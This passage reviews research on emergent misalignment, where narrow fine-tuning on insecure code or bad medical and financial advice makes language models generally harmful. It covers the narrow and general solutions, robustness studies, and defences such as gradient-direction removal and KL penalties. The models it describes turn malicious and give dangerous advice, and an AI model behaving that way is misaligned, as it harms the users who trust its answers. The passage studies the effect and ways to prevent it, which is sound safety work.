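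The strongest part of this evidence is the return to general harm after the penalty is removed. As a reader of the post pointed out, an added penalty is normally expected to raise the training loss, so the narrow solution's higher loss is not surprising by itself. But without the penalty, the objective is the same for both solutions, and gradient descent moves away from the narrow one.

It is less obvious why general harm should fit purely medical data better. One of the researchers suggested that a model following the narrow rule has to judge whether each question is medical, and that rare mistakes raise log loss sharply. Suppose the narrow and general models both normally give the training answer a probability of 90%, for an average loss of 0.105. If the narrow model misjudges 2% of the questions and gives the training answer a probability of 0.1% there, its average loss rises to 0.24.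 Another reader objected that language models recognise medical questions easily. A third replied that slight uncertainty is enough, since a question about jaw pain might be medical or dental. Nobody in the discussion had tested this explanation, and it would not explain why pretraining joins so many kinds of harm into one easily used feature.

### How robust is the general solution?

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for a less harmful solution by varying how the learning rate rose and fell during training. They found none with clearly better general behaviour at a similar or lower training loss. In most of their experiments, general behaviour became more harmful as the training loss fell. This is consistent with the results of Soligo and colleagues, but the different schedules may all have led to the same solution.

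They also fine-tuned models on people's answers to chemistry questions. Both the highest-rated and the lowest-rated answers made the models more harmful in general, but the lowest-rated ones did so more. Fine-tuning may therefore cause part of the effect by weakening earlier safety training, whatever the new examples contain.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, found that surface properties of the data matter too. They trained a model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. About 40 safe examples seemed to undo the harm and make the model resistant to the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and the model could become harmful again. They did reproduce the general harm, so their criticism is mostly about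 how easily it seems to appear and disappear.

### Removing the general rule without a list of forbidden topics

Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, treat emergent misalignment as shortcut learning. Every example in the insecure-code data combines a task, writing vulnerable code, with the persona of a malicious author, so the data provide no way to separate the two. They cite a control by Betley and others in which the same insecure code was presented as teaching material. Models trained on that version did not become generally harmful, which suggests that the persona, not the code, caused the misalignment.

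Their method assumes that learning the persona changes the weights in nearly the same direction in every example, while learning the task changes them in many directions. They first fine-tune normally and find the largest single direction in each weight change. They then discard that model and fine-tune again, removing the same direction from every gradient. This eliminated general harm in a coding model while keeping 98% of its performance on the task, and reduced general harm about fivefold in a small model trained on bad medical advice. If learning a task changed the weights mainly in one direction, the method could prevent the model from learning the task instead, so they advise inspecting the direction before removing it.

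Kaczér and colleagues compared several other defences. They applied a KL penalty to the fine-tuning examples, whereas Soligo and colleagues had applied theirs to other subjects. Kaczér's penalty prevented general harm, but it also blocked the narrow behaviour and hindered an arithmetic task that required unusual answers. Another defence was to name the unwanted feature in the training prompt, which described the model as an evil assistant. This worked well in a model with 32 billion weights but less well in one with 7 billion.

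The best defence overall was to mix in ordinary examples on which deliberately misaligned models made much worse predictions than the original model. These examples resemble the minority group in image datasets, because the general rule gives the wrong answer on them. Randomly chosen examples were less effective.

### Where fine-tuning does memorise

A model that becomes harmful on unrelated questions has learned something that carries over to new inputs, rather than just memorising its training examples. Learning isolated facts carries over less. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) fine-tuned a language model to match terms from the Gene Ontology, a catalogue of gene functions, with their identifiers. Of 379 terms left out of training that the model had got wrong beforehand, only 5.8% were ever matched correctly.

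Even those few cases may owe more to pretraining than to a new rule. Before fine-tuning, the model could produce some of the correct identifiers if the researchers made its word choice more random. At any point in fine-tuning, the model began getting these terms right at almost 14 times the rate of the others (hazard ratio 13.67).

Soligo and colleagues also found a case that may lie between the two. They trained a narrowly harmful model without a penalty by repeating a few examples, about four for the smallest adapter and 15 to 25 for a larger one. The model gave bad medical advice much less often than the one trained with the penalty, and sometimes all its harmful answers were in Mandarin. It may have stayed narrow because it partly memorised the examples, but the researchers did not test this.
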